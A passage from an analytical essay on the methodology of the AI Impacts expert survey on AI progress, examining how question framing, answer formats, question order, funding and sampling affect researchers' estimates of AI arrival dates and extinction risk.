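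In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace uses the 100-year median of 5% as a minimum for the risk with no deadline, which is correct if respondents are consistent. She also treats the similar medians with and without the deadline as evidence that the finding is robust to changes in the question. That argument works best for trivial changes, and adding a deadline is not trivial. Respondents who expect serious danger after 2123 should give a higher probability when there is no deadline.

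### Scope insensitivity

Another explanation for the equal medians is scope insensitivity, the tendency to give much the same answer regardless of the size of what is being judged. Someone estimating the chance that a dam will fail within ten years might picture it bursting, feel that this is unlikely and say 2%. If asked about fifty years, they might picture the same event, feel the same way and say 2% again.

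ESPAI respondents could easily overlook the deadline. No respondent saw both versions of the question, so they couldn't notice the deadline by comparing them, and it comes at the end of a long sentence about human extinction. A researcher who had settled on "unlikely but not negligible" before reaching the deadline could have typed 5 without reconsidering.

The six-point gap makes it doubtful that respondents ignored the limit completely, since the answers to both questions should then have had the same spread. It is much harder to rule out that they gave the limit too little weight, because nobody knows how far the answers should have fallen. The fall in the mean was about right if researchers would, on reflection, put nine tenths of the risk in the next 100 years, but far too small if they would put only half of it there.

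A shorter limit, such as ten years, would be a better test for scope insensitivity. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, HLMI had a 20% chance of being feasible by 2031. Anyone who thinks the danger depends on HLMI should therefore give a much lower probability for the next ten years than for the next hundred. If a group asked about the next ten years still gave a median of 5%, scope insensitivity would be the natural explanation.

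### Fixed probabilities and fixed years

AI Impacts varied its questions about arrival dates much more drastically, and the answers moved much further.

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a number of years and a probability. AI Impacts gives some respondents the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the years, which is the fixed-probabilities format. It gives others the years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI) and asks for the probabilities, which is the fixed-years format. The longest period for other milestones is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier edition, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the questionnaire.

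Both formats ask for points on the same curve, which shows the chance of HLMI rising over time. Someone who thinks that the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should write "20 years" in one format and "50%" in the other. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve fitting, both for HLMI and for the automation of all occupations:

| Format | What respondents estimated | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
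|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When researchers were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, their median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years. When they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues' averaged curves show the same doubling, from 17 years with fixed probabilities to 34 with fixed years.

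That 17-year difference is larger than the biggest change between editions of the survey, when the combined HLMI forecast moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. That change still seems to be real, because Grace and colleagues also found a clear shift when they compared only people who had used the fixed-probabilities format.

The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and it does so for more ordinary milestones, such as the automation of retail sales work. In that format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner, according to Adamczewski.

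Grace and colleagues don't explain the effect, but some respondents may have misread the fixed-years format. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten and a 50% chance in the twenty after that. The correct answers for 10, 20 and 40 years are 20%, 50% and 100%, because each includes the chance of earlier arrival. If the researcher instead divides 100% among the three periods and enters 20%, 30% and 50%, they appear to give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, when they mean within 20.

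About 200 people did make mistakes of this general kind, giving probabilities that fell as time passed, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, along with answers that summed to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Answers from anyone who misread the format but always gave rising numbers would have stayed in the data, though a great many people would have had to do this to double the median date.

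The fixed-probabilities format presupposes that HLMI will one day be 90% likely. A respondent who doubts this can enter 0% when given fixed years, but when given fixed probabilities must write "never" or invent a distant date. Few people seem to have written "never". AI Impacts replaced such answers with 100 million years, and only about four of them would be enough to produce the reported mean of about 457,000 years for the 90% point. Doubters may have preferred to name a date they didn't believe in.

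### All tasks and all occupations

Forecast dates differ even more between two milestones that sound almost identical. HLMI is about tasks, but AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labor. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task, or earlier.

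Respondents put it decades later in every edition. The table shows the year by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening, using figures from Grace and colleagues for the first three editions and from Portfolio for 2024.

| Edition | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
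| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Almost all of the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 editions, so the gap doesn't come from one badly worded edition.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between the two forecasts. They say it would seem to be a framing effect if the two milestones are the same event, but respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. Also, only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so anyone who thinks a war or an economic collapse might delay AI has a reason to give a later date for occupations.

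Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate a date for it. In 2023 their most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. No such questions lead up to the HLMI question, so respondents may take "every task" to mean ordinary tasks and overlook the most difficult ones.

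The researchers who reported the 2024 results were still unsure of the cause, according to Portfolio, but thought differences in the definitions and questions might contribute.

Another possibility is that respondents read "automation" as actually replacing workers, which would take longer than inventing machines that could do the work. The instructions for both milestones include "Think feasibility, not adoption". Yet according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted that paper, and researchers at the research organisation RAND revised and fact-checked it. If those researchers could miss the instruction, a respondent hurrying through the questionnaire could too.

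Adamczewski argues for combining tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly because he found that the press and other writers have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. His combined estimate for the 2023 survey, which uses medians instead of means, reaches 50% in 2073. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

### What the arrival dates mean for the extinction answers

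The doubling from 17 to 34 years doesn't imply that the extinction probabilities are wrong by a factor of two. Respondents gave those probabilities directly, and no extinction question had a fixed-probabilities version, such as one asking how many years it will take for the risk to reach 5%. The outcome-list question assumes that HLMI will exist, so answers to it shouldn't depend much on when respondents expect HLMI.

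Measured in percentage points, the extinction answers also look steadier than the HLMI answers. Switching format changed the median chance of HLMI within 20 years from 50% to 30%, while the mean answers to the general, control and 100-year extinction questions in 2023 all lay between 14.4% and 19.4%. But AI Impacts changed only a few words between these extinction questions and never reversed them as it did the HLMI question, so the results are little evidence of how a larger change would affect the answers.

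Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, even when averaged over many people. This applies to extinction at least as much as to arrival dates, because machine learning researchers know more about the pace of AI than about the survival of humanity, and a change of question format still doubled their arrival forecast. Framing effects are weaker evidence against the sincerity of researchers' worry, since a person can be sincerely worried without having a stable estimate in mind.

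Arrival dates also affect how much the 100-year limit should have mattered. If a catastrophe could happen only after HLMI and would follow it soon, the dates forecast for all tasks would put a little over 80% of the risk before 2123, not far from the 89% implied by the two means. If the danger depended on machines being able to do every occupation, only a little over half of the risk would fall before 2123, and the mean for the 100-year question should have been around 8% to 10% instead of 14.4%. The extinction answers fit the earlier dates much better, perhaps because researchers associate the danger with HLMI or because they mostly overlooked the deadline.

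The public data allow a rough test. AI Impacts assigned the extinction and HLMI timing questions independently, so about 400 of the people who got the 100-year extinction question and 800 of those who got the general one should also have given dates for HLMI. If respondents take the time limit into account, the 100-year answers should be much lower than the general ones among researchers who expect HLMI in the next century or later, but not among those who expect it soon. If the gap is equally small in both groups, scope insensitivity is the better explanation.

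## Answer formats: percentages, odds and lists of outcomes

AI Impacts has asked for the arrival date of HLMI in two opposite ways, but it has always asked for the chance of extinction as a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried another format with members of the public, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. If AI researchers' answers are as sensitive to format, an ESPAI median of 5% could represent almost any small probability.

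### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The experiment grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on various dangers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chances of global catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For comparison, the organisers put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

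Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the follow-up in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). His team went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in X to give each risk a "1-in-X" chance of happening.

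| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the ratio between them changed far less. The AI median was 40% of the total before and 50% afterwards, so the graduates seem to have had a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of the dangers are.

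### What made the answers fall

Karger's team changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the answers.

The format makes some numbers much easier to give than others. To enter 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a person has to type 0.0000067, and hardly anyone thinks in such numbers. In the odds format, 15 million is about as easy to type as 20. High probabilities are harder to give as odds, because whole-number odds offer nothing between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely can't enter that answer.

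Readers generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to express mild worry might therefore answer "5%" when asked for a percentage, but choose an X well above 20 when asked for "1 in X". However, this finding is about reading risks, and estimating them may work differently. It also gives no reason to expect answers to differ by a factor anywhere near 750,000.

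The examples seem to have had the stronger influence. Both new medians are within a factor of three of the newborn's chance of becoming president, as if people had placed extinction just beyond one of the rarest events on the list. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They presumably meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case their answers depended on which examples the researchers had listed.

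The graduates were also answering for the second time. A person who has said 5% and then sees a list of lightning deaths and future presidents may take the list as a hint that 5% was too high.

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. One group in each pair would see the examples, and nobody would answer twice. A fifth group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as the roll of a die. If that group still gave odds of one in millions, the format would explain most of the difference between the percentage and odds answers.

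### Could 5% stand for a tiny chance?

Sceptics can use this experiment to argue that a researcher who answers 5% may mean something like 0.0001%. Grace discusses this objection in the AI Impacts FAQ and doubts it for several reasons.

She argues that people whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feel they should enter a whole number, would choose 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to choose 5. The ESPAI answers partly support her, because some researchers were evidently willing to give very low numbers. About a quarter gave 1% or less on the general question in 2023, and about a quarter probably gave 0.1% or less on the 100-year question.

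But this assumes that people start with a number and round it. Many may start with a feeling that extinction is unlikely and then pick a number that sounds low. Karger says a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his account, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low figure, and then offered "maybe like 15%". If she meant 15% as an optimistic answer, someone who answers 5% can mean something close to dismissal.

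Grace also points to the many answers well above 5%. If 5% means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? This argument is convincing for the highest answers, since someone who thought extinction was almost impossible would not answer 70%, but it is less convincing for answers of 5%. Grace thinks it would be strange if many researchers truly put the risk above 10% and few put it around 5%, though a field could easily divide into people who take the danger seriously and people who find it far-fetched.

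If everyone who gave 5% or less on the general question in 2023 meant one in a million, the median would fall to one in a million. But the mean would fall by only about a tenth, and 47% of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance. The objection therefore seriously weakens the well-known median of 5%, but it does little to weaken the claim that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk.

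The college graduates' answers may have followed the same pattern. Karger says they changed their beliefs a lot, but a median can fall sharply when only the lower half and a few people in the middle change their answers. The two medians therefore don't show how many of the people who first said 10% or 20% later said one in several million.

Grace also replies that this effect is extreme and that, to her knowledge, only one study has found it. In September 2024, Karger said that his institute had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. AI researchers' answers may well shift less than those of college graduates, because researchers are used to working with probabilities and many will have discussed this risk before. But Grace and colleagues found that asking researchers for probabilities instead of years doubled their forecast for HLMI, although this effect is far smaller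 than a factor of 750,000.

Grace's best argument is that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate. There is even some reason to think they are too low. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.2 billion. At that rate humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. This doesn't show that the 5% answer is accurate, since both answers could be badly wrong.

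Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the actual figure was around 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate at least fourteen times higher and much more accurate. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said that nobody knows whether examples help on average.

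Pavel Atanasov was leading a study that tested different ways of asking about rare events, using events whose frequency is known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction in this way, and accuracy on nearer events is not much of a guide either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

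Finally, Grace says that if the effect were real and lasting, people would often lower their estimates after thinking more about the subject, but the researchers who have thought most about it give similar or somewhat higher estimates.

### Five outcomes that must add up to 100%

The format of the outcome-list question may help to explain why its mean for "extremely bad" was only 9% in 2023, against 16.2% on the general question. The assumption that HLMI will exist makes the gap harder to explain, as a little algebra shows. A person's answer to the general question ought to equal

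*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

where *p* is the chance that HLMI ever exists, *a* is the chance of catastrophe if it does and *b* is the chance of an AI catastrophe if it doesn't. If only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, *b* would be zero. Someone who was 90% sure of HLMI and answered 16.2% to the general question should then give *a* as 18%.

AI could also cause a catastrophe before it reaches the level of HLMI, but this hardly explains the difference between the two means. If the means were one person's answers and *p* was 90%, *b* would have to be 81%. That would mean that if HLMI never arrived, it was usually because some earlier AI had destroyed or disempowered humanity. A few researchers may believe that, but it can't be a common view.

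A better explanation may be partition dependence, which means that probability estimates depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. People often seem to start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. For example, they tend to give rain a higher probability when the options are "rain" and "no rain" than when they are "sunshine", "cloud" and "rain".

An equal split across five outcomes gives each one 20%. Most researchers think an extremely bad outcome is less likely than that, so a pull towards equal shares would raise their answers. The general question in effect has only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, so an equal share is 50% and the pull should raise answers more. This could help explain why answers to the general question are higher, and it would mean that even the 9% is somewhat too high.

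Respondents who have no idea and split evenly would answer 50% on the general question and 20% on the list. If everyone else gave the same answer to both, each 1% of respondents who split evenly would widen the gap between the means by 0.3 points, so a gap of 7.2 points would require 24% of respondents to do so. Based on the published spread of answers to the general question, at most about a fifth could have answered 50%, and the true share is surely smaller because people also gave answers such as 20%, 30% and 40%. A weaker pull toward an even split, affecting all respondents, fits no better because it would have made answers of 1% or less rare, and about a quarter of researchers gave such answers.

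A minority of respondents who split probability evenly among the possible answers would explain why the means differ so much when both medians are 5%. A few hundred people who give 50% on one question and 20% on the other change the means a lot but may not change the medians.

Only the list requires answers to add up to 100%, and this rule pushes high answers down. People who judge several outcomes one at a time often end up with a total above 100%. A researcher might feel that "extremely good" and "on balance good" each deserve 30%, "neutral" and "on balance bad" each deserve 20%, and "extremely bad" deserves 30%, for a total of 130%. If the researcher shrinks all five in proportion, "extremely bad" falls to 23%. The general question doesn't have this rule, and it doesn't mention any good outcomes that might take up some of the probability.

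A list of outcomes doesn't necessarily give better answers. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had people forecast a quantity either by giving a probability for each of several ranges or by naming values that the quantity had a given chance of staying below. The first method was less reliable. The result applies only loosely to categories such as "extremely bad", which aren't ranges of numbers, but it is a reason not to assume that dividing 100% among categories makes people more careful.

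The 2022 results weaken both partition dependence and the 100% rule as explanations. Both should have applied just as much that year, but the list's mean was 14% and the general question's was 15.7%, a gap of only 1.7 points. About 6% of respondents splitting evenly would account for that gap, a quarter of the share needed for 2023. Only 149 people answered the general question, so its mean has a standard error of 1.8 points, but even an error twice that size would widen the gap to only about five points.

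Almost all of the change came from the list question. The venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 are not an obvious cause, because Grace and colleagues report that respondents from those venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, and a change in who took part should have affected both questions. The format plausibly explains some of the 2023 gap, but it is unclear why the gap was so much smaller a year earlier.

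### 50% as "I don't know"

People who have no opinion about a yes-or-no question often say "fifty-fifty". Some mean that the two possibilities are equally likely, but others just mean that they don't know. This can produce a surplus of answers at 50%, known as the fifty-fifty blip.

Mandel and Irwin (2023) found the blip in an experiment that tested how well 1,202 people understood probabilities in an expert's report. The blip was weaker when the report gave numbers, with or without words, than when it gave only words. ESPAI's extinction questions ask for numbers, which should reduce the blip, but interpreting someone else's probability is easier than estimating the probability of human extinction.

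An answer in the middle of the scale can be hard to interpret. In the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that an argument was broadly correct. The argument was that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median answer in both years was "even chance (41-60%)". A researcher who had weighed the argument and found it finely balanced would choose that answer, but so might one who had never thought about it.

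A survey can tell respondents what its percentages mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI consciousness, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to happen. The definition of 0% should discourage people from entering 0 for a risk they think is tiny. These instructions don't help people who have no estimate, and a separate "don't know" box would probably identify more of them.

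If one in ten of the people who got the general question in the 2023 ESPAI typed 50 to mean "no idea", leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4% and the share answering at least 10% from 47% to 41%. The median would probably stay at 5%, because the 45th percentile of the combined answers to the three extinction questions was also 5%, according to Grace.

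## Whether the questionnaire suggests its own answer

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

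### What the critics object to

Dietterich dislikes the questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and he thinks almost any answers to these questions could support alarming conclusions. He likes some of the survey but thinks it concentrates on how much people should worry rather than on careful analysis of each risk.

His complaint about HLMI applies to the outcome-list question but not to the general, control and 100-year questions, where anyone who doubts HLMI can give a low answer for that reason. The general question's median was also 5% in 2023, so the assumption of HLMI can't have produced that figure. It is also hard to agree that almost any result would look alarming. Respondents could enter 0% for "extremely bad", and if nine in ten had done so, newspapers would presumably have reported that AI researchers see no danger.

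Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He thinks such vague ideas distract people from more urgent problems. More detail would make the questions clearer but might not lower the estimates. The control question names a mechanism, and its mean answer was higher than the general question's.

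Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving out two conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there might well rank the dangers differently, but inviting them would not change what the questions suggest.

### How naming an outcome can raise its probability

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives Dietterich's objection a possible mechanism. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. They compare the evidence that comes to mind for the description with the evidence that comes to mind for the alternative:

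judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

where B is the alternative to A and *s*, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. A description that spells out several possibilities usually gets more support than one that covers them all in a single phrase.

Suppose someone asks a driver how likely the car is to break down on a long trip. A breakdown is easier to picture than "no breakdown". If the support is 1 for a breakdown and 9 for no breakdown, the driver answers 10%. Suppose the question also mentions that the trip might go smoothly, or that traffic, roadworks or a wrong turning might delay it. "No breakdown" always included these possibilities, but naming them brings them to mind. If the support for the named possibilities adds up to 19, the answer falls to 5%, although the car is no more reliable.

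The general question mentions extinction and disempowerment but no futures in which humanity avoids both. Support theory therefore predicts higher answers to it than to a question that also mentions some of those futures. The outcome list is such a question, and its mean was much lower than the general question's in 2023 but only slightly lower in 2022. The two questions also differ in other ways.

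AI Impacts can't ask for the probability of extinction without mentioning extinction, but it could also mention the alternatives. It could give a random half of respondents the general question with an added sentence saying that AI might instead bring great benefits, cause lesser harms or change little. If their answers were much lower than the other half's, the usual wording would partly explain the survey's best-known results.

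### The order of the questions

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace points out that half of the respondents rated risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction, even as an example. Respondents then got the outcome-list question and, at the end, one of the three direct questions about extinction.

The questionnaire didn't start with human extinction for these respondents, but its list of risks went beyond everyday harms. Grace and colleagues describe one of the eleven scenarios as a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe. Respondents who rated that scenario had already thought about something close to extinction.

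The question order also protects the direct questions less than it protects the outcome list. By the time respondents reached the direct questions, they had already seen human extinction given as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Some had probably also read a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". When asked how important this problem was, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Respondents got no matching summary of an argument that the danger is small.

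Dietterich is right that many questions reflect an interest in catastrophe, but one gave respondents a chance to dismiss worries about AI. AI Impacts asked 671 people how far concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Researchers could use the public data to test whether rating the eleven scenarios first changed later answers, by comparing the half of respondents who rated them with the half who did not. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison. For the share giving "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about two percentage points, so an effect of four points or more would probably be visible.

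The scenarios, which AI Impacts appears to have added in 2023, might also help explain why the outcome-list mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Thinking about ordinary harms first could make extinction seem remote. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because people who rated the scenarios would have had to average about 4% while everyone else stayed at 14%.

### An extra example about bias

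AI Impacts ran one experiment on whether its examples affect the answers. In 2023 it asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined as research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI. Half saw four examples, including "research on long-term existential risks from AI systems". The other half saw the same four examples plus a fifth, about finding and reducing biases in AI models.

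Mentioning bias as an extra example made almost no difference. The two groups' average answers were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time. With groups of this size, the result also makes an effect of more than about a seventh of a standard deviation unlikely. The mention evidently did little to raise or lower the share of respondents who wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which was 70%.

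This answers a critic who thinks AI Impacts got its result on safety research by leaving out present-day harms. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because both groups saw the example about existential risk. Testing that objection would require removing the example for half of the respondents. Even then, the result would concern research priorities, and respondents might react differently to the example when estimating the probability of extinction.

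### Who pays for the survey

Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suspect that the movement influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigns on AI, told the magazine that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI. The article doesn't mention the survey's other main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

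In the FAQ, Grace replies that this kind of work has been easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, to attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put bias back in. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that beliefs at AI Impacts vary more than people think.

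Her reply is persuasive against the suspicion that the team adjusts its survey to get the answers funders want. But paying respondents affects only who takes part, not how the questions are worded. Funders also don't need to pressure anyone if they can choose researchers who already think extinction is worth asking about, which might be why the money was easy to find. The best protection against this kind of influence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions, so critics can judge them without knowing who funded the survey.

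### Asking researchers what worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London report AI researchers' answers to an open-ended question that doesn't name any danger: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

The paper criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for excluding other ways of thinking about risk. The second criticism is overstated, because ESPAI respondents who rated the eleven scenarios could also add a concern of their own, and 115 did.

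In June and July 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started, while Grace gives 4%, counting only the analysed responses. Both rates are well below ESPAI's. About 5% of those invited finished the UCL survey, compared with 14% who reached the last question of the 2023 ESPAI.

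Grace also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding 20% of the completed surveys. The team explains that it used only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The excluded respondents therefore probably hadn't done so, and nothing suggests that the team removed people because of their opinions.

The UCL survey has its own sponsors and aims. O'Donovan and colleagues first published its results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), as part of Public Voices in AI, a project funded by UK Research and Innovation, a public body. Their later paper urges policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. That doesn't make their open question a bad one, but each team's questions suit its own interests.

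### How the 3% depends on the categories

The open question received 3,718 written answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

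O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories from existential risk. ESPAI's control question covers parts of all three. Together they account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. The upper figure would be close to that for misinformation, the third most common worry at 8.8%. However, many answers about alignment and control may have nothing to do with catastrophe. The paper's example is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves people's interests.

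No worry could have scored very high, however the team drew the categories, because people could name only one and had thousands of possible answers. The most common category, malicious use, reached 10.6%.

In another question, the UCL team gave researchers a list of possible harms to choose from. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, compared with the 8.8% who named misinformation in the open question. The 8.8% doesn't mean that the other 91% aren't worried about misinformation, and the 3.4% for existential risk should be interpreted with the same caution.

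ESPAI's ratings show the same contrast between naming a worry unprompted and rating it on a list. The table compares answers to the UCL open question with the share of ESPAI respondents who thought a scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, though the categories match only roughly. The 2024 ratings come from Portfolio's summary of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

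| Worry | Named in UCL open question, 2024 | ESPAI rating, 2023 | ESPAI rating, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 86% | 83% |
| Manipulation of people or public opinion | 1.9% | 79% | 77% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% | 69–72% |
| Existential risk (UCL); powerful AI with the wrong goals (ESPAI) | 3.4% | over 30% | 43–46% |

Fewer people named manipulation than existential risk in the open question, but more than three quarters of ESPAI respondents thought manipulation deserved serious concern when it appeared on a list. Prompting seems to increase expressed concern about nearly everything, including the everyday harms that ESPAI's critics want it to emphasise.

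### Giving extinction 5% and naming something else

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and be almost certain that faked videos will mislead voters at the next election. If asked for their greatest worry, they could easily name the videos, because that problem is closer, more certain and easier to do something about. A colleague who gives extinction no chance at all might write the same answer, so the open question can't distinguish the two. Portfolio likewise concludes that the 3% result doesn't refute ESPAI's figures, because people can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

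ESPAI respondents showed both attitudes in the same survey. In 2024, 83% thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Only 46% and 43% had that level of concern about the two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. This seems odd, since such AI is the best-known potential cause of such a catastrophe, but the concern ratings covered only the next thirty years, and some respondents may have been thinking of other routes, such as engineered viruses.

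The UCL result is harder to reconcile with the highest ESPAI answers. About a quarter of those who got the general question in 2023 gave a probability of 20% or more. If the UCL respondents held similar views, at least two thirds of those with such high estimates must have named some other worry first, even counting every answer about alignment, control and disempowerment as a fear of catastrophe. The UCL sample was broader, so its members may have been less worried about extinction. Otherwise, many researchers who give a one-in-five chance of catastrophe must expect it to be far off, have something milder than extinction in mind, or be less worried than their estimate suggests.

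## Who answered and who did not

Careful wording can't correct the bias that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. AI Impacts got replies from 17% of the researchers it invited in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

Part of the latest fall in the response rate comes from a difference in how it was calculated. Grace and colleagues divide the 2023 replies by the number of working email addresses, while the 10% that Portfolio gives for 2024 is based on every address AI Impacts wrote to. Including the 1,607 dead addresses lowers the 2023 rate to just under 14% and reduces the fall from five percentage points to three or four.

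A low response rate makes non-response bias possible but doesn't prove it. If researchers don't answer because they are busy or never see the email, those who do answer are a fair sample even at a 10% response rate.

Grace and colleagues consider their response rate typical of large expert surveys. They cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, who found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They add that scientists and other specialised groups often respond less.

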